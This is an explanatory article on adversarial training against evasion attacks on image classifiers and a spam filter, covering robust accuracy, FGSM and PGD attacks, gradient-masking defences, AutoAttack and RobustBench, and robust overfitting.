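# Adversarial Training with Generated Samples: How Far It Restores Classifier Accuracy under Evasion

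## Why accuracy on a test set does not measure resistance to evasion

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, files into malware and harmless software, or photographs into the objects they show. Developers train a machine-learning classifier on labeled examples instead of writing the sorting rule by hand. The training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs agree with most of those labels. To check whether the model has learned something general, developers hold back some of the examples as a test set and measure the share of these unseen examples that it labels correctly. This share is called clean accuracy, and ordinary benchmarks report it.

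An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier mislabels it, without changing the model or its training data. Spammers attempt this when they misspell tell-tale words, as do people who wear a mask in front of a face-recognition camera. If the input's true class has not changed, the altered input is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. It also cites real-world cases. ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. The 2025 text remains the latest final edition, although NIST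 (2026) released a draft of a new one on 9 November 2026 that concentrates on attacks on agentic systems (AI models that take actions through software).

The usual defence is to train the classifier on generated samples, which are inputs made by an algorithm or another model. How much accuracy this restores depends heavily on the measure, and accuracy on unaltered inputs is the wrong one.

### An average and a worst case

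Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its true label, and $D$ for the distribution from which both the training data and the test data come. Clean accuracy on the test set estimates

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)=y\big].$$

Accuracy is an average, and random sampling estimates averages well. Ten thousand test images are enough to estimate an accuracy near 98% to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

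An attacker does not sample at random. The attacker takes one input and searches its surroundings for whichever version the classifier gets wrong. The quantity that matters is then the robust accuracy,

$$A_{\text{rob}}(\epsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x')=y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\epsilon\big],$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two inputs and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. An input counts as correct only if every permitted alteration leaves its label right, so a single bad point in the neighbourhood is enough to lose it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, draw the same contrast in terms of loss, the penalty for a wrong answer. Their expected risk is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)]$, and their adversarial risk is $\mathbb{E}[\sup_{x'}\ell(f(x'),y)]$, with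 the supremum (the highest value) taken over the neighbourhood of each $x$. Since the unaltered input belongs to its own neighbourhood, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Nothing in the definitions stops it from being zero while clean accuracy is 98%.

Random testing is a poor way to find out whether a classifier resists evasion. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary who looks for it may find it quickly.

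The choice of $d$ and $\epsilon$ is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For images, researchers commonly let the attacker change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ (the $\ell_\infty$ limit). This limit suits malware badly because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a malware author does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still works. Tests on malware therefore ideally use realizable examples, which are altered programs that actually run. Attackers' goals also differ. A malware author gains when a malicious file is classified as harmless, but gains nothing when a harmless file is classified as malicious. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals but can often submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker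 fully knows how the defence works, following the old principle from cryptography that keeping a design secret gives only short-lived protection.

Many papers report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that get the label the attacker wants, instead of robust accuracy. This rate is hard to use or compare across papers without its denominator, because papers differ on whether an input must have been labelled correctly before the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly, and only 90 remain correct after an attack that aims only to cause a wrong label. Robust accuracy is 9%. The attack caused 810 new errors. Dividing these by the 900 inputs that were originally correct gives an attack success rate of 90%, while dividing them by all 1,000 gives 81%. The rate is 91% if the 100 original errors also count as successes.

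### How small changes add up

A classifier can label thousands of unseen images correctly and still fail on one that has been barely altered. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that needs only a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and chooses a class by whether the score $w^\top x + b$ is above or below zero.

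Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values (three per pixel) on a scale from 0 to 1, and let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker may move each value by $8/255$, about 3% of the scale, which a viewer would hardly notice. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each value up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every one of the 3,072 changes then pushes the same way, and the total shift is

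$$\epsilon\, m\, n = \tfrac{8}{255}\times 0.01\times 3072 \approx 0.96,$$

with $m$ the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of values.

Whether 0.96 is a lot depends on how far from zero the score was. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 0.96 corresponds to a probability of 72%. The attacker can therefore overturn any decision that the model held with less confidence than that. A decision held at 99% has a score of about 4.6 and would survive. But the shift grows with $n$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with weights of the same size the shift would be about 47, enough to reverse practically any decision. (Weights may well be smaller in a model with more inputs, so this is an illustration of the scaling and not a forecast.)

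Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by $8/255$ with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel, and the classifier's score typically shifts by about 0.017, some 55 times less than under the attack. A test set can therefore contain any amount of ordinary noise without including anything close to the one combination of changes that defeats the classifier.

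Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits attacked with $\epsilon = 0.25$. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness, and used this idea to design a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes how the model's loss responds to each input value, then moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and pulls the input back whenever the total change exceeds the size limit.

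### A digit classifier and a spam filter

In *Evasion Attacks*, a teaching study presented in March 2026, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer ran both attacks on a small neural network. They trained it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and it reached a clean accuracy of 98.63%. They then attacked the test images with full knowledge of the network, using several values of $\epsilon$ on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

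| Largest change per pixel ($\epsilon$) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 97.67% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 97.58% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

The network's accuracy falls to 0.41% in the last column, where $\epsilon$ is 0.30. A change of that size is nearly a third of the distance from black to white and plainly visible, although a person can still read the digit. At 0.02 and 0.05, the values on either side of the $8/255$ in the linear example, the network kept most of its accuracy. Accuracy under evasion should be reported with its $\epsilon$, because 0.41% and 94% are both correct figures for the same model.

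The gap between the two attacks matters as much as the fall in accuracy. At $\epsilon = 0.15$, a tester using only FGSM would have reported 60% robust accuracy. PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 32% under the same limit because it searched more effectively for inputs that the network misclassifies.

In their second experiment, Hummel and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to separate spam from legitimate text messages. Its clean accuracy was 98.75%, almost the same as the digit network's. They then applied a preset series of edits to a few spam messages from the test set: swapping letters for look-alike digits, adding stray spaces, and appending a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." None of the edits made the filter classify a spam message as legitimate, and in most cases the spam probability hardly changed.

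This is weak evidence that the filter is robust. The digit attack used the network's own gradients to find the most damaging changes to each image, whereas the text edits came from a list that was not fitted to the filter and were applied to only a handful of messages. In terms of the formula above, the experiment tested a few points in a neighbourhood containing an enormous number of possible rewordings, without searching for rewordings that would fool the filter. The edits were so undirected that, in one spam message the filter had originally missed, the swapped characters raised the spam probability from near 0 to near 1, which helped the filter catch it.

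Hummel and colleagues are careful to call the text experiment a controlled robustness evaluation rather than a demonstration of evasion. But the two experiments don't fully support their broader conclusion that vulnerability is "strongly modality-dependent", because the attacks differed in strength as well as in whether they targeted images or text. Separating these effects would require an optimised attack on the spam filter or preset smudges on the digits.

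### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Computing robust accuracy exactly would mean checking every permitted alteration of every test input, which is out of reach for most models of practical size. Testers run an attack instead. Call it $a$; for each input it returns one altered version $a(x)$, and the tester reports

$$A_a = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(a(x))=y\big] \;\ge\; A_{\text{rob}}(\epsilon).$$

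The inequality holds because $a(x)$ is only one point in the neighbourhood. An error there proves that the input is not robust, but the classifier may get $a(x)$ right and still fail at another point. An attack may therefore fail because the classifier is strong or because the search was weak, and we cannot tell which from the accuracy alone.

Uesato and colleagues use "obscurity to an attack" to mean the gap between a model's true adversarial risk and the risk measured with that attack. In 2018 they showed how wide this gap could be by retesting several published defences with stronger attacks, including one that estimates a useful direction from trial changes and so works even where a defence has made the gradients useless. PixelDefend, a defence for small colour images, had 75% accuracy under its original style of evaluation but less than 10% under the new attack. A denoising defence for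 larger photographs fell from 75% to zero. For an adversarially trained network, they started from 47% and could conclude only that the true accuracy was lower.

A tester can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy by running several attacks and scoring each input by the worst result, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends. If one attack fools the classifier on half the test images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack but zero when each image is scored by its worst result. AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, combines the results of a fixed set of four attacks in this way. Hummel and colleagues instead repeated PGD at $\epsilon = 0.15$ from five random starting points and gave the accuracy of each run, between 32.36% and 32.54%. The narrow range shows that the measurement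 is stable, but not what share of images the classifier gets right in all five runs, which is at most 32.36%.

### Training on generated samples

The obvious remedy is to train the model on altered inputs with their correct labels. The two ways of doing this differ in when the altered inputs are generated.

Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the current model at each step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network this way on an equal mixture of clean digits and FGSM examples, and its accuracy on FGSM examples rose from 10.6% to 82.1%. Later versions replace FGSM with PGD and treat training as a min-max problem, in which the model is trained to minimise the highest loss the attack can find.

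Adversarial retraining is simpler. The developer attacks the finished model once, adds that fixed batch of examples to the training data, and trains again. This takes much less time, especially when each example is slow to make. But the examples exploit the old model's weak points. Retraining moves the boundary between classes, which may create new weak points that the batch does not cover.

Adversarial examples are one kind of generated sample. Another is ordinary synthetic data, meaning new images or texts from a generative model that resemble the original training set. These samples fill in the distribution $D$ where real examples are scarce. They aren't designed to target the classifier's errors, so any help against an attacker is indirect unless the developer also turns them into adversarial examples during training. Developers also make variants of known attacks, for instance by having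 a language model reword a previously caught malicious request. These variants start from real attacker behaviour but tend to stay close to it, so a new kind of attack may differ greatly from them.

How the samples are generated matters more than how many there are. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on digits with added random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. Its error rate on FGSM examples stayed at 86% with one type of noise and 90% with another. The linear example predicts this result because random changes almost never line up with the harmful direction, so training on them teaches the model little about it.

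### Four tests for a hardened classifier

The rise in accuracy from 11% to 82% measures only how well the model resists the attack it trained on. The test is worth running because a defence that fails it has failed altogether, but a model could pass by learning the quirks of one method. The same experiment gives a small hint of this. FGSM examples made against the original network caused 19.6% errors on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made against the trained network itself. An attacker with full access ought to do at least as well as one working from an outdated copy. Most likely, one-step FGSM had become worse at finding adversarial examples for the trained network, and part of the apparent gain came from examples that still existed but that FGSM missed.

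Testing with a held-out attack, one not used in training, shows whether the resistance carries over. The attack may search more effectively within the same limit, or it may make a different kind of change, such as rotating images when the training examples had altered pixel values. Carlini and colleagues argue that failure against rotations does not refute a defence that was never claimed to cover them, but it does show users a limit of that defence. Real attackers may also use methods that researchers do not train on. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

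An adaptive attack is harder to pass. Its designer studies the finished defence and builds an attack for it, bound only by the threat model. If the developer changes the defence, the attack has to be designed again for the new version. In the digit study, Hummel and colleagues tried a simple defence that rounds each pixel to one of 16 shades. Accuracy on PGD examples at $\epsilon = 0.15$ rose from 32.47% to 46.56%, but the test was not adaptive, because they reused the examples they had made against the unprotected network. An attacker who knew about the rounding would have allowed for it, and the 14-point gain might have shrunk or vanished. They present the result only as an illustrative baseline, and it supports little more than that. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues looked for a reason each of thirteen published defences might fail,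 built an attack around that reason, and got past all thirteen. These attacks undermined the original evidence for the defences, though Tramèr and colleagues add that some of the underlying techniques may still have merit.

The remaining test measures accuracy on later data. Both formulas above assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution $D$ as the training data, but malware, spam and AI-written text change as new programs, campaigns and language models appear. This change, called concept drift, lowers accuracy even if nobody attacks the classifier in particular. The tester trains the classifier on material from before a certain date and tests it on material from after that date. A random split would hide the problem because it puts old and new material in both the training and test sets. Training on adversarial examples made from last year's malware may not help the classifier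 detect next year's, so a classifier that does well on the other three tests may still do poorly on this one.

### Counting false alarms

A detector looks for a harmful minority, so even its clean accuracy needs to be broken down into true and false positive rates. The spam study's test set contained 71 spam messages and 487 legitimate ones, so a filter that flagged nothing would have scored 87% accuracy. The study's filter caught 66 of the 71 spam messages, a true positive rate of 93%, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 487 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 0.41%.

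Even this small false positive rate makes most alarms false when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful. At the rates just given, the filter catches about 930 of the 1,000 harmful messages and flags about 4,100 legitimate ones, so about four in five alarms are false. At a false positive rate of 5%, there would be almost 50,000 false alarms a day, and the staff or users who deal with them would soon switch the filter off.

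Most detectors give each input a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which an input counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, a tradeoff shown by the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Evaluators therefore fix a low false positive rate, often 1% or less, and measure the share of harmful inputs the detector catches at that rate.

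Holding the false positive rate fixed matters even more once a detector has trained on generated attacks. Such training can teach a model to tell attacks from harmless inputs, or it can merely make the model more likely to flag any input. A detector that flags every input catches every evasion attempt. A higher detection rate under attack is therefore a gain in robustness only if the false positive rate has not risen.

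## Image classifiers trained on attacked images

Researchers developed adversarial training largely on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck. Each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels, so experiments need fairly little computing power, but the task is much harder than reading handwritten digits. An ordinary network labels about 95% of the test images correctly. If an attacker who knows the network can change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy falls to about zero, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* confirmed. Unless stated otherwise, the CIFAR-10 figures below use this limit, which papers write as $\epsilon = 8/255$ or 0.031.

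### One step of PGD training

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the change made to the image. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that raises the loss most for a given image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the worst version of each image replaces the original. The formula covers every permitted change, however the attacker finds it, so if training could push its value close to zero, hardly any image would have a permitted change that fooled the network.

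Mądry and colleagues used PGD to approximate the inner maximum. To see what happens in one training step, follow a single colour value that starts at 120 and may therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. The program first shifts it by a random amount within the limit, say to 125. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Only the sign matters. The value moves by a fixed step size, here 2, so a positive sign takes it to 127. The program computes a fresh gradient for the altered image, and another positive sign would take the value to 129. That is over the limit, so the projection pulls it back to 128. In symbols, each step is

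$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta^t,\,y)\big),$$

with $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the operation that cuts every change back to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

The weights stay fixed until seven such steps have produced the finished adversarial example. The program then computes the loss on a batch of attacked images with their correct labels and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. This changes the network, so the attack on the next batch starts from scratch.

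It isn't obvious that training on attacked images works, because the worst alteration to an image changes as the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the exact worst point still gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. But these networks aren't smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

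"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also tested whether PGD comes close to the worst case. For a handful of test images, it ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the permitted neighbourhood. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The paper therefore conjectures that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. The experiment can't rule out a rare, much worse point that none of the runs reached.

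### Why single-step training failed

The adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 solves the inner problem very crudely, with one FGSM step of the full permitted size. It succeeded on digits against the same attack used in training.

When Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM images, the networks learned to classify those images but did poorly on unaltered ones and showed no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces a very restricted set of alterations because it computes the whole change from the gradient at the original image. A network can lower its training loss by becoming correct throughout the neighbourhood of that image, but it is easier to bend the loss surface close to the image so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. This only defeats an attacker who computes the gradient once. The network may also learn to read the true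 label from the alteration itself, since FGSM uses that label to compute it.

The 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples* reports that networks trained on FGSM examples resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones. There were signs of the same anomaly in the digit experiment. The problem largely goes away when the perturbation limit is very small, because the loss is almost linear over a short distance and a single FGSM step lands near where PGD would have ended up.

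### What PGD training restored

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' wide residual network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. The figures below are for PGD training, as shares of all test images.

| Attack on the PGD-trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, as in training | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made against a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
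| PGD, 7 steps, made against an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

Training therefore raised robust accuracy by about 46 points and lowered clean accuracy by 8 points. An attacker could still get a wrong answer on more than half the images, and Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory". As expected, accuracy was higher when the attacker knew less about the network. A tester who used only attack images taken from an ordinary network, as in the last row, could easily have concluded that the problem was practically solved.

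Adversarial training worked much better on digits. With attacks limited to $\epsilon = 0.30$, a PGD-trained network kept 89.3% accuracy, compared with 0.41% for the undefended digit network of Hummel and colleagues.

Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A robust network must separate the whole neighbourhoods around images of different classes, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. Very small networks gave every image the same label when trained on PGD attacks, although they learned the task well enough from unaltered images.

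### Defences that hid their gradients

Papers of the time reported higher robust accuracy for several other defences, often without adversarial training. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the network's gradients useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

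Thermometer encoding shows how this happens. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero or undefined. The attack ran the real network forwards but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell from 50% to zero. A version that added adversarial training had reported 80% accuracy, but the attack reduced it to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. That network had learned to resist only the weak attack it was trained on, the only kind its designers had managed to run through the encoding.

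Other defences randomised the input or the network, but an attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Still others passed the image through so many successive computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

*Obfuscated Gradients* also lists warning signs that a tester can check without inventing a new attack. Results are suspicious if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, if random search finds errors that gradients miss, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. The thermometer results had already shown the second sign, since images made against a different network cut accuracy to 67% while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%.

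By 2020 the designers of nearly all new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* still broke thirteen such defences. Its most useful finding for adversarial training is that combining it with another defence often gives weaker protection than using it alone, although many papers claim the combination is stronger than either part. This can happen because the network can't learn from adversarial examples that the training attack fails to find. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output jump at the slightest change of input. Its reported accuracy under attack was 50.0% when combined with adversarial training. The new attack averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the overall slope despite the jumps, and accuracy fell to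 0.16%.

A less drastic case was a classifier built from adversarially trained detectors, one per class. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack, and saw little wrong with its evaluation except a poorly chosen loss function in the attack. With a better loss function, the attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37% at a 5% false positive rate, again lower than PGD training alone achieves.

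### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Building an attack by hand for every new defence takes expert time, and few readers of a paper will do it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that anybody could run without tuning. They traced many inflated results to two weaknesses in PGD.

The fixed step size is one. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. The other weakness is the usual loss function, cross-entropy, whose gradient fades as the network grows more certain. Multiply all of a network's class scores by 1,000 and every decision stays the same, but the computer rounds the winning probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. PGD then has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein added a loss that such scaling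 can't affect:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The difference can be enormous. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy kept 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Its accuracy under the full test was 40.2%.

AutoAttack runs four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, a targeted Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio loss, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, a black-box random search that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models without random components and measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper reported in every case but one. In 13 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points. A defence by Wang and Zhang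 fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and one by Pang and colleagues from 31.4% to zero. The PGD-trained network released by Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, and several defences that had been reported as stronger scored below it.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard. They fixed the attack limits ($8/255$ for CIFAR-10) and ran AutoAttack themselves on each submission. They don't accept networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at the time of use, which roughly matches the list of ways to hide gradients. They acknowledge that this could exclude a defence that works, but no standard test gives trustworthy figures for such designs. Because designers may also fit their defences to a fixed test, the leaderboard flags suspicious results and shows a lower figure whenever someone finds a better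 attack.

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) still describes AutoAttack as the standard benchmark, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as the test widely considered most reliable.

Why did PGD training lose only three points when others lost thirty or more? Mostly because it changes nothing except the weights. The finished network has ordinary, usable gradients and no extra component that an attacker could remove or approximate. Its training attack was also a decent version of the test attack, so improvements in search were worth only a few points. And Mądry and colleagues had made a modest claim, having already tried to lower the number with more steps, other losses and transferred images. The 44% is still an upper bound. But they had published the network with an open invitation to attack it, and a bound that moves so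 little under that much effort is probably close to the truth. (CIFAR-10 is a fixed collection, so none of this measures accuracy on later data.)

### The loss of clean accuracy

In 2017, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by eight points, and that loss is still about typical. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's $8/255$ leaderboard with ordinary networks. On average, their clean accuracy was 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary network, which reaches 99.5%, and 7.6 points below that of an ordinary network with the same or a similar design. Bunzel had to use a related design for more than half of the models, but the average gap for the 41 exact matches was nearly the same, at 7.9 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average gap for exact matches was 14.0 points.

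The best-known attempt to manage the loss is TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It splits the robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change can push them across. The training loss has a term for each:

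$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to penalise any change in the network's output under attack, whether or not the output was right. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to stability and less to clean accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, the TRADES network had 84.9% clean and 53.1% robust accuracy, against 87.1% and 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES was therefore about nine points better on attacked images and about two points worse on clean ones, though much of the gain turned out to have another source, discussed under robust overfitting below.

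Researchers disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The usual argument that it is uses an artificial task in which every image contains one strong clue that gives the right label 90% of the time and thousands of faint clues that together give it 99% of the time. Each faint clue is smaller than $\epsilon$, so an attacker can reverse them all. A network that relies on the faint clues scores 99% on clean images but fails under attack, while one that ignores them scores 90% on both clean and attacked images. In this task, no training method can produce a network that scores 99% on clean images and also withstands the attack.

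Real photographs from different classes may always be more than $2\epsilon$ apart. If so, there is a classifier that is correct on every image and throughout its neighbourhood, and the observed loss of accuracy comes from too little data, too small a network or poor training. The method in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) fits this explanation. It adds unlabelled images and trains the robust network to agree with an ordinary network's labels on them, both with and without an attack.

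Bunzel's ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98, so clean and robust accuracy have improved together. Larger networks and generated training images account for much of this. Yet none of the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could pair with an ordinary counterpart at this limit matched that counterpart's clean accuracy. On each of two other leaderboards, one model beat its counterpart by 0.4 points, which could easily reflect a better training recipe. The limit may also be too generous. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from a small study with human viewers, that about 10% of the images AutoAttack produced against its best network no longer fitted their original label, so a network that still gives that label disagrees with what people see.

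For a given network, a small gain in accuracy under attack can come with a much larger loss of clean accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) retested an existing method, ReBAT, with a stronger attack in the later part of training. At the best checkpoint, clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.7% to 50.9%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a better balance than nine recent methods on CIFAR-100, but it scores balance as the average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. Weighting the two equally suits an operator who expects about half of all inputs to be attacks, and most operators expect far fewer.

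### The cost in computation

Seven PGD steps mean seven extra gradient computations for every update of the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of the now common ten-step version at nine times that of ordinary training. (A simple count would give eleven. The attack's gradients are probably cheaper because they don't involve the weights.)

Going back to a single attack step reduces computation, and Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can work if the step starts from a random point. Their network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.2%, close to the 44.0% of the original PGD-trained network. But single-step training can still lead to what they named catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to PGD partway through training. The network can still learn the shortcut that defeated the 2014 method, so anyone who trains this way has to keep testing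 it against PGD.

Adversarial training also takes more computation as the network grows. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that robust accuracy depends much more on a network's size and design than clean accuracy does, which makes robust models hard to obtain on a realistic budget. One response is to train a large robust network once and then train a smaller one on its outputs.

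### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that accuracy on attacked test images can fall if adversarial training continues too long. In ordinary training, test accuracy tends to keep rising slowly or at least hold steady, so developers usually train a network for as long as they can. The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack throughout training. Accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the size of the weight updates. The network then kept improving on attacked training images but got worse on attacked test images, finishing at 48.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

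So stopping early cut robust error by eight points, as much as several years of new methods had. Plain PGD training stopped at its peak had a robust error of 43.2%, while TRADES had reported 43.4% against a similar attack. TRADES also needed early stopping, since its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues let it run to the end. Tests with AutoAttack support the comparison, with robust accuracy of 53.4% for their early-stopped network and 53.1% for TRADES, although the networks were not the same size. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test set, which makes their result look slightly better than it should. A developer would have to choose it using a separate set of images.

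The cause is still under study. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the decline is much milder at a limit of $2/255$ than at $8/255$, and investigates whether features shared by several classes explain it. Other work attributes the decline to memorisation of training images that the network can't classify robustly by learning general patterns. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to the min-max objective. The attacker's goal is a wrong label, but the standard formulation maximises a surrogate loss instead. Giving the attack its own objective, separate from the loss that training minimises, reportedly eliminates the overfitting.

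*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* is less optimistic, and in May 2026 still called robust overfitting a central failure mode that early stopping and averaging the weights over time only partly relieve. The disagreement may partly be about whether a cure must raise peak accuracy or only prevent the later decline. Several recent methods prevent the decline. In the ReBAT comparison above, AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training was within 0.3 points of its best value for both methods under their standard settings, and *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) also reports a minimal gap. But these methods have barely raised the peak. Both methods in the ReBAT comparison peak near 51%, and parameter interpolation beat its best rival by between 0.4 and 2.2 points on three datasets, so a developer who stops training at the right moment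 already gets most of the benefit.

Rice and colleagues tried the standard remedies, including penalties on large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images. None did better than early stopping except training with additional unlabelled images, which gave erratic results but sometimes produced a more robust network. This agrees with the theory reviewed in *Does Order Matter* (2026) that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even for very simple tasks, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

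## Adding millions of generated images to adversarial training

So far, the most successful way to make up for CIFAR-10's shortage of training images is to let a generative model make more.

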